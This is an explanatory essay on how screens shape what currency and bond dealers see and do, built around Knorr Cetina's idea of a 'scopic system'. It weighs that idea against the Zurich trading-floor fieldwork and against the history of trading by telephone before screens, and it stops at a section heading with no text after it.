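# How screens shape what currency and bond dealers see of their markets

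## What do currency and bond dealers do, and what is on their screens?

Currency and bond dealers are traders, mostly at large banks, who quote prices at which they will buy and sell and also trade on the bank's own account. Their markets have no trading hall, so a dealer in London or Zurich sees the current prices of dollars or government bonds on desk screens, and does most of the buying and selling there too. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina argues in *How are Global Markets Global?* that such screens form a "scopic system", which gathers a scattered market and shows it to everyone in it at once. Whether she is right depends largely on details such as which prices the screens show and whether anyone has to honour them.

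### Trading without an exchange

Futures and most shares trade on exchanges. Currencies trade "over the counter", meaning that each deal is a private contract between two banks or between a bank and a client. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger report in *Global Microstructures* that dealers at the large Zurich bank they studied estimated that their network included about fifty institutions in 1998. Government bonds trade in much the same way. MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues (2020), in *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?*, describe a market in which clients, even the biggest hedge funds, trade with dealers rather than with one another. Dealers also trade among themselves, often through a broker who brings two of them together.

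When someone asks a dealer for a price, the dealer quotes one price for buying and another for selling. Suppose a dealer in dollars against Swiss francs quotes 1.3890 and 1.3895 for $10 million. The dealer will buy dollars at the lower price, called the bid, and sell them at the higher price, called the ask. The person asking can accept either price or decline both, but cannot haggle. The gap of 0.0005 francs is the spread. If one person sells $10 million to the dealer at the bid and another buys the same amount at the ask, the dealer earns 5,000 francs.

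The dealer can lose money in the time between the two callers. After buying $10 million at 1.3890, the dealer has a position, and if the dollar falls and the best available buyer pays 1.3870, the position has lost 20,000 francs. Dealers also take positions on purpose, because they think a currency is about to move. The bank limits how much they can trade and lose, but according to Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, it lets them form their own opinion about the currency.

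These two roles, quoting to others and betting for the bank, can conflict. *The Market as an Object of Attachment* (Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, 2000) describes an obligation to keep offering deals even when the market is moving against the dealer who quotes. Dealers take this obligation seriously. Their international association's code of conduct reprints a typed exchange between two dealers who had just agreed a currency option on 10 million Swiss francs. The caller then asked for a price in 3 million German marks and got none. He demanded to know whether the other dealer had ever heard of reciprocity, the option deal fell through, and the caller declared the relationship finished.

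A firm price binds whoever quotes it. When a dealer types 1.3890 and 1.3895 in answer to a request, those prices are firm for as long as the caller needs to say yes. A bank may also show indicative prices, such as 1.3890 and 1.3900, on an information page for anyone to read, but these don't commit it to trade.

The Zurich research centred on spot trading, the exchange of one currency for another at the current price. A deal can take a fraction of a second, and the money moves two business days later. In the major currencies, each dealer handled a single currency pair.

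### Why bond prices fall when yields rise

A government bond is a loan to a state. Most bonds pay the same fixed interest throughout their life, so when interest rates change, only the price can adjust. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, from the US securities regulator, works through the case of a ten-year Treasury bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays 3 per cent a year in two instalments. A year later new bonds pay 4 per cent. Nobody will now give $1,000 for the old bond, since the same money buys $40 a year elsewhere instead of $30. Its price drops until a buyer who holds it to the end also earns 4 per cent a year, which is what "a yield of 4 per cent" means. That price is $925. To get there, take the eighteen half-yearly payments of $15 still to come and the $1,000 at the end, and discount each at 2 per cent per half-year:

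15/1.02 + 15/1.02² + … + 15/1.02¹⁸ + 1,000/1.02¹⁸ ≈ 925

If rates had fallen to 2 per cent, the same calculation with 1.01 in place of 1.02 would give a price of $1,082. "Yields are up" and "prices are down" therefore mean the same thing, and a dealer who owns bonds loses money when this happens. The longer a bond has until it matures, the more its price moves for the same change in yield.

Bond futures are contracts to buy or sell a government bond on a later date at a price agreed now. They trade on exchanges, so everyone can watch the price of, for example, the ten-year German bond future change on screen all day, while the bonds themselves are traded privately. The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom, in *Out of the Pits*, describes training in 2000 at a London firm whose traders dealt on screen in futures on two-, five- and ten-year German government bonds. Their main technique was to buy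 one maturity and sell another. The ten-year price swings more than the two-year price, and the steadier contract limits the loss on the more volatile one. A bond dealer can use futures more simply: after buying €20 million of bonds from a client, the dealer can sell futures within seconds and carry much less risk until a buyer for the bonds is found.

### Order books and requests for quote

Dealers who want to trade with one another need not ring round for prices. They can leave orders with an electronic broker, a system that ranks the orders, shows the best prices without names and matches trades. The full list of waiting orders is the order book, and the quantity waiting at each price is its depth. A small invented book for dollars against Swiss francs could look like this, though how much of it a dealer actually sees depends on the broker's rules:

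| Dollars wanted | Bid | Ask | Dollars on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.3891 | 1.3893 | 3 million |
| 8 million | 1.3890 | 1.3894 | 10 million |
| 12 million | 1.3889 | 1.3895 | 6 million |

The spread here is 0.0002 francs. A dealer who needs $5 million at once buys 3 million at 1.3893 and the other 2 million at 1.3894. A more patient dealer adds an order to the bids at 1.3891 and waits, though it may never be filled. The trainees in Zaloom's account made this choice with two mouse buttons. The left button added an order to the waiting bids or offers, and the right button immediately sold to a bidder or bought from a seller. Pressing the wrong button, which they called "fat-fingering", left them with the opposite of the position they wanted.

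Bond clients mostly trade by request for quote instead. A pension fund that wants to buy €20 million of a German government bond asks three dealers for a price on screen. They quote 99.52, 99.50 and 99.53 per 100 of face value, and the fund buys at 99.50, for €19.9 million. Unlike traders using an order book, who can't see who wants what, all three dealers learn which fund is asking and for how much. The two who lose the trade also know that another dealer has just sold €20 million of that bond.

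### A currency desk in the late 1990s

The Zurich trading floor held about 200 dealers in shares, bonds and currencies, seated in rows of six to twelve. Bruegger, a former trader, worked there as a participant observer in 1996. In *Traders' Engagement with Markets*, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger count up to five screens in front of each dealer and describe what was on them.

The most important service on a dealer's screens was EBS, an electronic broker. Its prices were firm, and a dealer could trade on them with a keystroke. EBS had largely replaced human "voice brokers", though a broker still shouted prices and asked for deals all day over an intercom on the desk.

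The second was the Reuters dealing system, on which dealers typed to one another. Their conversations looked like terse e-mail. One dealer asked for a price, the other gave it, and the first accepted or declined. A beep announced each new caller, and a window at the side of the screen showed the caller's code and request to every dealer in that currency, so a junior dealer could answer when a senior one was too busy. One dealer might have four conversations open at a time.

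Dealers used the two systems together, drawing on the broker's prices even for deals made outside it. For example, a caller might type a request for a price in $20 million when the broker shows the order book above. The dealer sees 1.3891 and 1.3893 and builds a quote around them. A dealer who already owns too many dollars might answer 1.3889 and 1.3892, which puts off sellers and tempts buyers. If the caller buys, the unwanted position shrinks by $20 million. If the caller sells anyway, the dealer can try to sell the dollars through the broker to the waiting bidders.

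Dealers could not trade through anything else on their screens. One screen showed indicative prices from banks around the world, but a dealer who liked one had to contact the bank and ask for a firm price. Another window showed whether the dealer was "long" a currency (owned it) or "short" (owed it), the deals they had done that day, and their running profit or loss. This window covered only the dealer's own trading, but a dealer could hardly quote a price without it, as the shaded price for $20 million shows. The screens also carried headlines, commentary and scheduled announcements of economic figures from firms such as Reuters, Bloomberg and Telerate.

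The last item, the bank's internal bulletin boards, was newer. From 1996–97 its dealers used them to post what they saw and some of what they did. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger reproduce a few entries from one night. At 2:24 Tokyo passed on a rumour that the French central bank was already in the market. At 3:29 Singapore reported buying $50 million against Swiss francs, at 1.3895, for a German bank. At 7:19 London had bought German marks against francs for a Scandinavian bank's own trading desk. The broker showed prices without names, but these entries identified, or nearly identified, who was trading. Only the bank's own staff could read the boards, whereas dealers at rival banks also had the EBS and Reuters screens.

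Knorr Cetina and Bruegger picture what is on dealers' screens as concentric circles. Dealing prices and conversations are always at the centre. Indicative prices, the dealer's accounts and some of the news form a second ring, and the remaining headlines and commentary are outside it. The news in the second ring changes with the story dealers in the market are following.

They also write that dealers had to do the vast majority of their deals on screen to stay in the market. That fits a spot dealer at one of the world's biggest currency banks, but not the whole currency market of the time. *Towards Increasing Complexity* (2024), by Federal Reserve economists on Liberty Street Economics, puts the electronic share of trading at nearly 60 per cent now and less than half that in 1998, when many deals were still made by telephone. Some of the difference between their account and the 1998 figure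 may come from how trades are classified. *The foreign exchange market* (Chaboud, Rime and Sushko, 2023) gives Bloomberg chat as an example of what the central banks' 2022 survey counts as "direct voice" trading. If the earlier figures treat typed conversations the same way, they understate how much dealing happened on screen.

### A bond desk

A bond dealer's screens are at least as crowded. *PACAM Treasury Trade* describes how a dealer in US government bonds prepares to quote, and reports as many as six screens. Dealers arrange their screens to their own taste, but those who trade the same product end up watching similar information.

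Bond dealers have more products to watch than currency dealers. A dealer in dollars against francs watches one exchange rate, while a dealer in five-year Treasuries watches the newest issue, which trades constantly, and older issues that trade much less but that a client may still ask about. Yields put bonds with different interest payments and end dates on a common scale, so the dealer can work out a price for a bond that seldom trades from the yields of frequently traded bonds with similar end dates.

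Dealers trade with each other and with clients on separate systems. For Treasuries, MacKenzie and colleagues give the examples of BrokerTec, an anonymous order book for trading between dealers, and Bloomberg's platform, where dealers and clients know each other's names. The order book began as a place where a dealer who had bought bonds from a client, such as an asset manager, could shed the risk by selling them to another dealer. Coalition Greenwich's *The evolution of the U.S. Treasury CLOB* (central limit order book) finds that dealers still use it this way, but that they now often sell to trading firms that are not banks. Dealers also reduce their risk by selling futures or finding a buyer at another desk in their own bank. Barnes reports in *Market Structure* that dealers now trade more Treasuries with clients than in the inter-dealer market.

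A bond dealer can trade at will in the windows for the inter-dealer order book and futures, but can only answer client requests, not start them. The prices that dealers publish on Reuters and Bloomberg are partly advertising. *The STP Flow of Debt Instrument Trades* describes how a client can compare the published bids and offers, then telephone the dealer with the best one or send an order electronically. Bloomberg messages are the bond market's closest equivalent to the Reuters conversations in Zurich. They can contain gossip or views on the market, and can also lead to a trade.

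### The desk in 2025 and 2026

A currency dealer from the Zurich floor would recognise most of what is on a desk today, but would not find one window that shows the market price. *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, counts more than fifteen platforms on which clients can deal with several banks. Clients either request quotes or trade on prices that dealers stream continuously. Software called a liquidity aggregator collects prices from many venues in one display. EBS and its rival order book, once owned by Reuters and now by Refinitiv, handle a much smaller share of trading than they used to, but Chaboud and colleagues find that most of the market still takes its reference prices from them and from currency futures in Chicago. Algorithms enter most of the orders, and by 2022 people typed in only about 15 per cent of the volume on EBS.

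The distinction between firm and indicative prices has also blurred. Most of the newer platforms allow the quoting firm a "last look". When someone tries to trade on its price, the firm's computer has some milliseconds to check that the price is still current and that the other side has credit, and it can refuse the trade. EBS and Refinitiv do not allow this on their order books, so a price on an aggregator's display can be firm or very nearly firm, depending on where it came from.

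Much of the trading also never reaches a shared screen. BIS reports that dealers now match more than 80 per cent of customer trades inside their own bank, setting one client's purchase against another's sale, and other dealers do not see those trades. Clients still use the telephone and chat for less standard contracts and for large spot trades, where showing the full size on a platform could move the price against them. The Teller Window, a New York Fed publication, reports that almost three-quarters of spot trading is electronic, but only about a quarter of trading in currency swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later.

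## What does it mean to call dealers' screens a scopic system?

Knorr Cetina developed the idea of a scopic system because she thought other sociologists misunderstood markets like this one. Since the 1980s, many of them had followed Mark Granovetter in explaining markets by the ties between buyers and sellers. In their account, people deal with friends, relatives and firms they trust, and hear about opportunities from them. But in Zurich she watched dealers buy millions of dollars from somebody whose name they could not see. Preda and Knorr Cetina (2022), in *Karin Knorr Cetina*, discuss how she came to study finance, and she picks the scopic system as probably her most important concept.

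### Pipes and scopes

In a network, things move along ties between particular people. Some sociologists call these ties "pipes". Suppose a dealer in London notices that a large American bank is selling dollars and tells a friend in Zurich, who tells a friend in Singapore. All three can sell before the price falls. A dealer whom nobody calls finds out later, perhaps by losing money.

A scope collects information from many places and shows it to everyone. Knorr Cetina takes the word from the Greek for "to see", as in "periscope", and compares the mechanism to an array of crystals that gather light, focus it on one point and send it out again. If the American bank sells $13 million into the order book shown earlier, it uses up the two highest bids, and the best bid on every dealer's screen drops from 1.3891 to 1.3889. The dealer without friends sees the change as soon as anyone else does, though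 the broker's screen doesn't show any of them who the seller was.

Knorr Cetina contrasted networks with scopes in *From Pipes to Scopes* (2003). In *The Temporalization of Financial Markets* (2007), Knorr Cetina and Preda describe coordination through networks as relational and selective, because a tie reaches only the people at its ends, whereas a scope shows a large audience the same things at the same time. They argue that at least some markets moved from networks to scopes as they developed.

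The Zurich dealers counted about fifty institutions in their network. For every bank to compare prices with every other by telephone, they would need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 separate links. If each bank instead sends its orders to one system and watches the result, fifty connections are enough.

Knorr Cetina calls coordination by scope "flat" because all the dealers have the overview and nobody directs them. A control room also gathers scattered activity in one display, but someone there gives orders. The dealers still depend on companies to build and maintain their overview. At the end of 2001, Reuters had more than 300,000 terminals installed and Bloomberg more than 150,000. These firms supplied the equipment, the news and the price pages, partly by using dealers as informants. The "human input" in a scopic system includes the firms' work as well as the dealers' typing.

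### How the screen brings the market near

Knorr Cetina uses the term "appresentation" for what happens to a distant market on screen. It comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. Edmund Husserl used it for what people take to be there along with what they see. For example, someone looking at the front of a house takes it to have a back. In *Traders' Engagement with Markets*, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger credit the term to Husserl, but elsewhere they credit it to Alfred Schutz and Thomas Luckmann, who brought phenomenology into sociology.

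They use the term in a plainer sense than Husserl's. The screen brings something distant and invisible so near that a dealer can respond to it. When someone in Singapore enters a bid, a dealer in Zurich can sell to that person almost at once. The two are "response present", meaning that each can answer the other without delay from far away.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger also draw on Schutz's account of how strangers can share an experience. In his example, two people watch a bird in flight. Neither knows what the other is thinking, but each can tell that the other is following the same bird at the same time, and so can say "we saw a bird". Schutz thought the two had to be in the same place. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger drop this condition and replace the bird with the market. When the United States publishes its unemployment figures, for example, dealers on several continents have been waiting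 for the release and see the same number at the same time. They can't see one another watching, but each knows that the others have money at stake and sees prices move as they react.

The two authors argue that dealers would share this experience even if they made every deal through the electronic broker and never typed a word to one another. This contradicts network theory, in which people without ties have nothing to coordinate them. However, the authors infer this from how the screens work. They had no such market to observe, since all the dealers they studied also had colleagues, contacts and friends.

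### Dealers react to a picture they help to make

Knorr Cetina calls the system reflexive because dealers' reactions change the prices they are watching. A televised football match also reaches a large audience at once, but the viewers' reactions don't change the score. If a dealer buys all the dollars on offer at 1.3893, the lowest ask on the broker becomes 1.3894. A second dealer takes the rise as a sign that the dollar is going up, and buys too. The ask rises again, and the first dealer may take this as confirmation, although his own purchase started the rise. Dealers could also set a "stop loss", an instruction for software to sell automatically once the price fell below a chosen level, and the sale then changed what everyone else saw on their screens.

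One Zurich dealer said he tried to find out where the market "hurts". If most dealers already own dollars and the dollar won't go any higher, he reasoned, one of them will sell. The buyer doesn't want to keep the dollars either and sells them on, and the price falls faster and faster. This can happen without any change in the American economy. The dealer was treating prices as evidence of what other dealers own and fear. Dealers could reason the same way in a market run by telephone, so his account doesn't show that screens make such falls more likely.

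Knorr Cetina also calls the system performative, meaning that dealers trade on it as well as watch it. A dealer who types "buy" in answer to a quote has made the purchase. An airport departures board also gathers information from many airlines and shows it to everyone in the hall, but passengers can only read it. Knorr Cetina takes this sense of "performative" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that saying "I promise" is already promising. Sociologists of finance often use "performativity" to mean that economic theories help to make markets behave as the theories describe. Preda and Knorr Cetina touch on that idea, but she says she is not a performativity theorist.

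### A market that lasts as long as its updates

Knorr Cetina argues that only the frame of a dealer's screen stays fixed. The prices, requests and headlines inside it are themselves events, and each lasts until another replaces it. This differs from the usual idea of the world as a fixed place where things happen. She compares the screen to a carpet that unrolls a little way ahead of someone walking on it, with threads that come together as the walker steps on them and separate again behind. Knorr Cetina and Preda call the market "metastable", a term from physics, because it holds still just long enough for somebody to trade, and the trade then changes it.

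She calls the whole changing display a "flow". Dealers use the same word for large purchases and sales that may move the price, such as a company's purchase of francs to pay for a Swiss rival. Her term also covers the on-screen commentary on such a purchase.

The carpet metaphor, taken literally, makes the market sound more fleeting than it is. A bid remains good until the dealer who placed it withdraws it or somebody sells to it, which can take minutes in a quiet hour. A dealer who bought $10 million in the morning still owns them after the record of the deal has scrolled away. But a price quickly loses its value as news. Knorr Cetina defines the information on screen by its newness, and by that definition a bid that everyone has seen is hardly information any more, even though anyone can still sell to it.

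The flow also moves from one time zone to the next. As Tokyo closes, its dealers and analysts send summaries to colleagues in Europe, who see them on their screens along with closing prices and overnight headlines. Europe and New York then trade at the same time for several hours, often hectically, and after New York closes there is a lull until trading picks up in Tokyo. Option dealers, whose contracts run for weeks or months, hand their whole book to colleagues in the next time zone every evening. Deals are recorded in Greenwich Mean Time so that dealers in New York and Sydney agree on the date the money is due.

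Knorr Cetina writes that the market arrives "whole" in each new time zone, and admits this is somewhat simplified. People have to write the summaries, and they leave things out. In her description of the handover, dealers telephone and message friends in the earlier time zone to ask what happened.

### When the screen becomes part of the situation

The sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied everyday encounters, defined a situation as a place where people can see and hear one another. Dealers side by side at a desk are in such a situation, but most of what they have to respond to is elsewhere. *The Synthetic Situation* (2009), a lecture Knorr Cetina gave to sociologists in Goffman's tradition, proposes calling a situation "synthetic" when electronic projections on a screen add information to it and require the people in it to respond.

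Such a situation consists, wholly or partly, of information. A dealer who doubts a headline can check it only against more information, usually on another screen. The situation also changes constantly, which Knorr Cetina calls "ontological fluidity". Zurich dealers ate lunch at their desks and asked a colleague to watch the market when they stepped out, because it would have changed by the time they came back.

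The third feature is harder to accept. She argues that a synthetic situation can become a "role-other", a party to the interaction whose attitude people take into account as they would another person's. She and Bruegger had already described dealers this way, using the philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that people become social by learning to see themselves from someone else's point of view. A dealer with no position can look at the market from outside. After buying dollars, the same dealer says "I'm in the market" and, like the dealer who looked for where the market hurts, starts asking what everyone else owns, what would frighten them, and how their fear would affect the price of dollars.

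The "other" in his reasoning is a crowd of people he can't identify. The example doesn't require the market to have its own point of view. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger concede part of this when they call the exchange between dealer and screen "skewed", because dealers imagine the market's position while the system only adds up reactions and runs programs.

### The dealer who called the market a "greater being"

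Some dealers talked about the market as if it were alive. One, who speculated for the bank in Zurich, told the researchers it was "a life form" with being in its own right. Sometimes it all came together, he said, and sometimes it was random and directionless. When the interviewer asked whether he meant a third thing or the other person in a deal, he answered, "As a greater being."

The interviewer had just asked whether the market was independent of the dealer and beyond his control, which may have influenced his answer. But he had called the market a life form before that question. He had also called it an "invisible hand", a phrase from Adam Smith, so his description drew partly on theory. He ended by saying that "we" are a sum of our parts, or that "it" is, which leaves open whether the being is anything more than the dealers.

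Knorr Cetina and Bruegger build a theory of attachment on interviews like this. They call a lasting bond between a person and a thing "postsocial", and suggest that such bonds are taking the place of some human relationships. In *The Market as an Object of Attachment*, they argue that the market suits such a bond because nobody ever finishes learning about it. They contrast the market with a tool, whose workings people can take for granted, and compare it to an open drawer of folders that reach back indefinitely into a dark closet.

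The idea that people are always wanting something comes from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In his story, a small child sees a complete and well-controlled person in the mirror, feels nothing like that inside, and spends the rest of its life trying to close the gap. Dealers had more specific wants. They wanted to meet the yearly profit target the bank set for each of them and to earn a larger bonus than the last one. They also compared themselves with the floor's star dealer, who traded dollars against Swiss francs and might make or lose half a million in a day.

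Dealers always lacked some information they wanted about the market. A bulletin-board entry about marks bought for a Scandinavian bank, for example, gave the amount and the currencies but left out the price and the client's name. A dealer who wanted these had to ask around, and by the time he had an answer, the market had moved and there was something else to find out. The authors argue that dealers are tied to the market because they keep wanting to know more and the market is never complete.

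Attachment to the screen fits much of what the researchers saw, including dealers who went home after eleven hours and kept following prices on handheld Reuters devices. But money also explains much of this behaviour. A dealer with an open position can lose money by looking away, and in Zurich the yearly bonus was often several times the basic salary. The study has no group of people with the same screens but no bonus, which would help separate attachment from incentives. The most striking statement of love for the job, from a trader who said they would do it for nothing, comes from Jack Schwager's 1992 interviews with traders, not from Zurich.

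The authors call the chain of wants a convenient way to describe desire and don't insist that Lacan was right about infants. They also accept that the same activity can be studied as ordinary work. Someone can therefore reject the theory of attachment and still agree with Knorr Cetina about how screens coordinate dealers.

### What the Zurich fieldwork can support

The study began when Bruegger, who was working at one of the big Zurich banks and wanted to write a doctorate, gave a talk at Knorr Cetina's colloquium at Bielefeld University in Germany. She had just finished a long study of physicists at CERN and was looking for another global subject. She tells Preda that she was "immediately hooked" on her first visit to his trading floor, partly because it seemed to point to the future of capitalism, and she did not choose it as a typical trading floor.

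*Global Microstructures* gives the fullest account of what the two of them did. They call the main bank GB1 to protect its identity. It ranked among the world's top five or ten banks by revenue or market share in currency trading. Their material from it consists of:

- twelve months of participant observation by Bruegger in 1996, during which he took part in the floor's activities 60 per cent of the time;
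- 36 full days of joint observation, spread over twelve visits from May 1997;
- 90 taped interviews of an hour and a half each, 62 of them with spot and option dealers and the others with salespeople, managers and analysts;
- 100 transcripts of typed conversations, which they drew at random from a much larger collection and analysed.

The researchers also studied two other Zurich banks for comparison. GB2 was a smaller currency bank that ran day, afternoon and night shifts from one floor. They observed trading there, collected transcripts and recorded seven interviews in 2000 and 2001. They found no difference from GB1 in the systems dealers used, the form of their conversations or how they attended to the market. At the other bank, a private one, they looked only at investment management and financial analysis, so it provides little evidence about dealing.

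This is good evidence for how experienced spot dealers at a leading bank worked and talked. Bruegger, a former trader who spent a year on the floor, could tell an ordinary quote from an odd one, and repeated interviews over several years let dealers explain themselves. The material can't show how common anything was. Dealers decided which transcripts the researchers could have, so even transcripts drawn at random from the collection are not a random sample of the bank's conversations. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger acknowledge this and warn that the number and location of the floors also limit how far their findings generalise.

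The researchers rely on dealers' accounts to extend their findings to other cities. Dealers who had recently moved or travelled told them that floors elsewhere had practically identical technology and practices, and that a dealer could fly to Tokyo and start trading the next day. That is plausible for banks of the same rank, but it doesn't extend to smaller banks or corporate clients, and the main study didn't cover bonds. The dealers were also an unusual group. None was over 33, and all but one of the dealers, chief dealers and salespeople were men.

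A more serious limit for the theory is that every currency floor studied had the same kind of screens. Shared screens could explain why GB1 and GB2 resembled each other, but the two banks also shared a city, a code of conduct and a way of training juniors on the job, any of which might produce the resemblance. To learn what screens contribute, one has to compare dealers with and without them. The evidence for that comparison comes from published history and the memories of older dealers, who, before Reuters put prices on screen, spent much of their day telephoning and telexing to find them out.

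### Did screens replace dealers' networks?

If scopes replaced pipes, ties between dealers should have come to matter less. Knorr Cetina's best figure on this is the dealers' own estimate that roughly 80 per cent of trades or more went through the anonymous electronic broker. At most 20 per cent went through typed conversations, and not all of these were between friends, since any accredited bank could ask another for a price. By this estimate, only a small minority of deals depended on a relationship.

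The estimate is less certain than it looks. Five years earlier, in *The Market as an Object of Attachment*, she and Bruegger wrote that dealers made their deals "predominantly" through typed conversations. Both statements may be right for their time. *Global Microstructures* reports that trading shifted towards the broker after the euro arrived in 1999, though dealers at GB2 thought the shift was levelling off. Typed conversations may therefore still have carried most deals when Bruegger worked on the floor in 1996. The estimate also counts trades, not dollars, so it could understate the share of trading done through conversations if dealers used them for larger amounts. She and Bruegger say they have no figures on the share of deals between long-standing partners.

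Knorr Cetina's answer is that the screen took the networks in. Coordination by scope, she writes, "includes networks but also vastly transcends them". Friends typed to one another in a window beside the broker's prices. It helps to go through the desk item by item and ask which parts meet the definition of a scope that people can also trade on:

| On the dealer's desk | Gathers material from many banks? | Who sees it? | Can the dealer trade on it? |
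|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic broker | Yes | Dealers at all connected banks | Yes |
| Typed conversation | No | The two dealers and their desks | Yes |
| Indicative prices | Yes | All subscribers | No |
| News and commentary | Yes | All subscribers | No |
| Bank's bulletin board | Only through its own staff | Staff of that bank | No |
| Dealer's own position | No | The dealer and supervisors | No |

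Only the electronic broker meets every criterion. A typed conversation appears on a screen but works like a pipe, connecting particular people and excluding everyone else. Knorr Cetina could reply that the scopic system is all the windows together, so no single window has to do everything. That is fair, since dealers do combine the windows. But the combination differs from dealer to dealer, because each bank has its own bulletin board and each dealer has different friends.

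Dealers also still relied on friends for information that the anonymous broker couldn't provide. Friends told one another who was buying, how much, and whether they thought the price had gone too far. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe this as an exchange of gifts, in which dealers gave information without asking for anything immediately and expected some back later. Before he had a price, one caller revealed that he wanted to sell, which is safe only with a friend. A dealer might even make a deal mainly to keep such a friend. A bank and its counterparty also had to have accepted each other's credit before they could trade.

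The screen therefore replaced networks for finding the current price and, at least by the early 2000s, for finding someone to trade with, but not for learning who was behind the prices. *Global Microstructures* is more cautious than the later chapter and fits this evidence better. It argues that relational ties "reinforce, rather than form" the basis on which dealers coordinate in time.

### Is the screen the market, or how dealers know it?

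Knorr Cetina and Bruegger make the strong claim several times that the market exists only on screen. *Traders' Engagement with Markets* adds that the screens' core elements help to constitute a reality rather than represent one "out there". A weaker claim is that the screen is the main way dealers know a market that extends beyond it. Their writings contain both claims. *The Market as an Object of Attachment* also says that the picture on screen never quite catches up with the market and always gets some of it wrong, which is hard to make sense of if the market exists only on screen.

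Their argument for the strong claim, that the market is on the screen, rests on how dealers trade. Dealers make nearly all their deals by pressing keys on the electronic broker. The system's record of a match does not represent a deal made somewhere else, in the way a photograph represents a house that would be there without it.

The premise is sound, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Even if every deal happens on some screen, there may be no screen that shows all the deals. If two banks agree on $50 million in a typed conversation, the deal appears on their two screens, and a dealer at a third bank sees nothing. The price on the broker need not move until one of the two banks tries to sell the dollars on. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger acknowledge that some trades are visible only within one floor or one bank, yet they still speak of "the" market on screen.

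*Traders' Engagement with Markets* counts the dealing and information systems behind the display as part of the screen. This makes the strong claim more believable, because it then means that this market exists in its electronic systems, including their hidden records. But dealers can't see most of what those systems hold, so the claim no longer means that the market is what appears in front of them.

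The interviews fit the weaker claim better. When the researchers asked one experienced dealer what the market was, he answered "everything", and his first example was how loudly someone was screaming. Knorr Cetina takes him to mean the many things found on financial screens, but dealers hear screaming across the floor or over the broker's intercom.

The dealer who spoke of a greater being also said that the market was "99.99999% anonymous". When Knorr Cetina quotes him in *How are Global Markets Global?*, she adds in brackets that he means the market on screen. In the earlier papers, the brackets contain only "the market", and Knorr Cetina and Bruegger also include his explanation that he could claim to know only an extremely small part of it at first hand. He found the orders that the bank's salespeople shouted across the floor completely transparent, but the messages on his screens often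 were not.

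## Is the market really on the screen? Evidence from before screens and from outages

Dealers traded currencies long before they had price screens, and every few years a technical failure shuts down some of the screens for a morning. Both situations test the claim that the market exists only on screen. If the claim is right, little of the market should remain when the screens fail. If the screen is only how dealers know the market, they should find other ways to trade, though probably slower and more expensive ones.

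### Finding a price by telephone

A currency trading room in the early 1970s had desks, telephone lines and a calculating machine. Some rooms may have had a booth in the middle for taking international calls in quiet. Dealers had to order each call abroad through the telephone company. A ticker printed headlines and hints about prices, "50 meters a day" according to a former participant who spoke to Knorr Cetina.

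None of this gave a dealer the current price of dollars in another city. A former chief of trading told her that he constantly had to find out the rates in other countries. He telephoned banks abroad, and other banks sent him telexes, some to trade and some only to learn the dollar's rate against the franc. Every morning he collected the opening rates of the Danish, Swedish and Norwegian crowns and other European currencies. Traders converted them into Swiss francs and wrote them on big sheets for the wall. A rate on the wall was only a starting point, because Swiss banks settled rates by haggling, "like in a bazaar".

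The first screens changed little. They displayed photographs of sheets that clerks still filled in by hand. Someone had to telephone or telex for every number, and only the bank's own staff saw the screens.

In 1973 the news agency Reuters launched Monitor, a computer system that showed currency prices from many banks together with news. The prices were only indicative, so dealers still had to telephone or telex a bank to trade. In 1981 Reuters added a dealing system, which started with 145 institutions in nine countries and reached Hong Kong, Singapore and the Middle East within a year. It let two dealers agree a deal on screen in two to four seconds.

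For eight years dealers read prices on a screen but traded elsewhere, so the market can't have existed only on screen during that time. This is consistent with Knorr Cetina's argument that the market moved onto the screen over time, with Monitor as a partial step. But we can use those eight years to ask which of the changes she describes needed on-screen dealing and which needed only a shared view of prices.

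### Why prices in different cities came together

The most important of these changes concerns price gaps between cities. Suppose a bank in Zurich is selling dollars at 1.3895 francs while a bank in London is buying them at 1.3900. Anyone who buys $10 million in Zurich and sells it in London earns 5,000 francs. This trade, which dealers call arbitrage, closes the gap because the purchases push the Zurich price up and the sales push the London price down.

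A dealer with only a telephone had to call banks one by one to find a gap between their prices. If each call took three minutes, calling ten banks took half an hour, and the first quote was out of date before the tenth arrived. A bank in London might also have changed its price while the dealer was waiting for an operator. Gaps could therefore last, and a dealer with good contacts could make a living from them.

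With Monitor, dealers at all subscribing banks could see both prices at once. Nobody had to honour those prices, but they showed which two banks to call. Knorr Cetina argues that price gaps then disappeared quickly, because many dealers tried to exploit them at the same time, and that arbitrage between cities became less important.

The mechanism is convincing, but it is harder to say how much of the change it explains, because much else changed in the same years. Governments had effectively fixed exchange rates since 1944 under the Bretton Woods agreement, and most currency deals served companies that had foreign bills to pay. The United States abolished its exchange controls, the legal limits on moving money across borders, in 1971, Britain by 1979 and Japan in the early 1980s. A dealer who sees a better price abroad can't use it if the law bars sending money there. The market also grew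 from $36.4 billion a day in 1974 to $1.5 trillion in 1998, and more dealers looking for price gaps would have found more of them even by telephone.

Whatever the screen contributed to this did not depend on dealing through it. Knorr Cetina credits Monitor with showing dealers, from its launch, where prices stood and who might be ready to deal. Dealers still made their deals by telephone and telex.

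### Telerate and the bond market

American government bonds went through similar stages, but on-screen trading took much longer to follow on-screen prices. Telerate, a New York company founded in 1969, started with on-screen prices for companies' short-term debt. In 1972 it added Treasury prices from the broker Cantor Fitzgerald. Before that, bond dealers had to call round for the price of a Treasury, much as currency dealers did. Afterwards, subscribers could see it on a screen, but they still traded by telephone.

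Electronic trading in Treasuries became common only around the turn of the century. Tradeweb, a request-for-quote platform, opened in 1998, and BrokerTec followed in 2000. For more than twenty years before that, Treasury dealers saw the same prices on screens but traded by telephone. The screens probably influenced how they traded, though it would be odd to say that their market was on the screen.

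### Two mornings without Bloomberg

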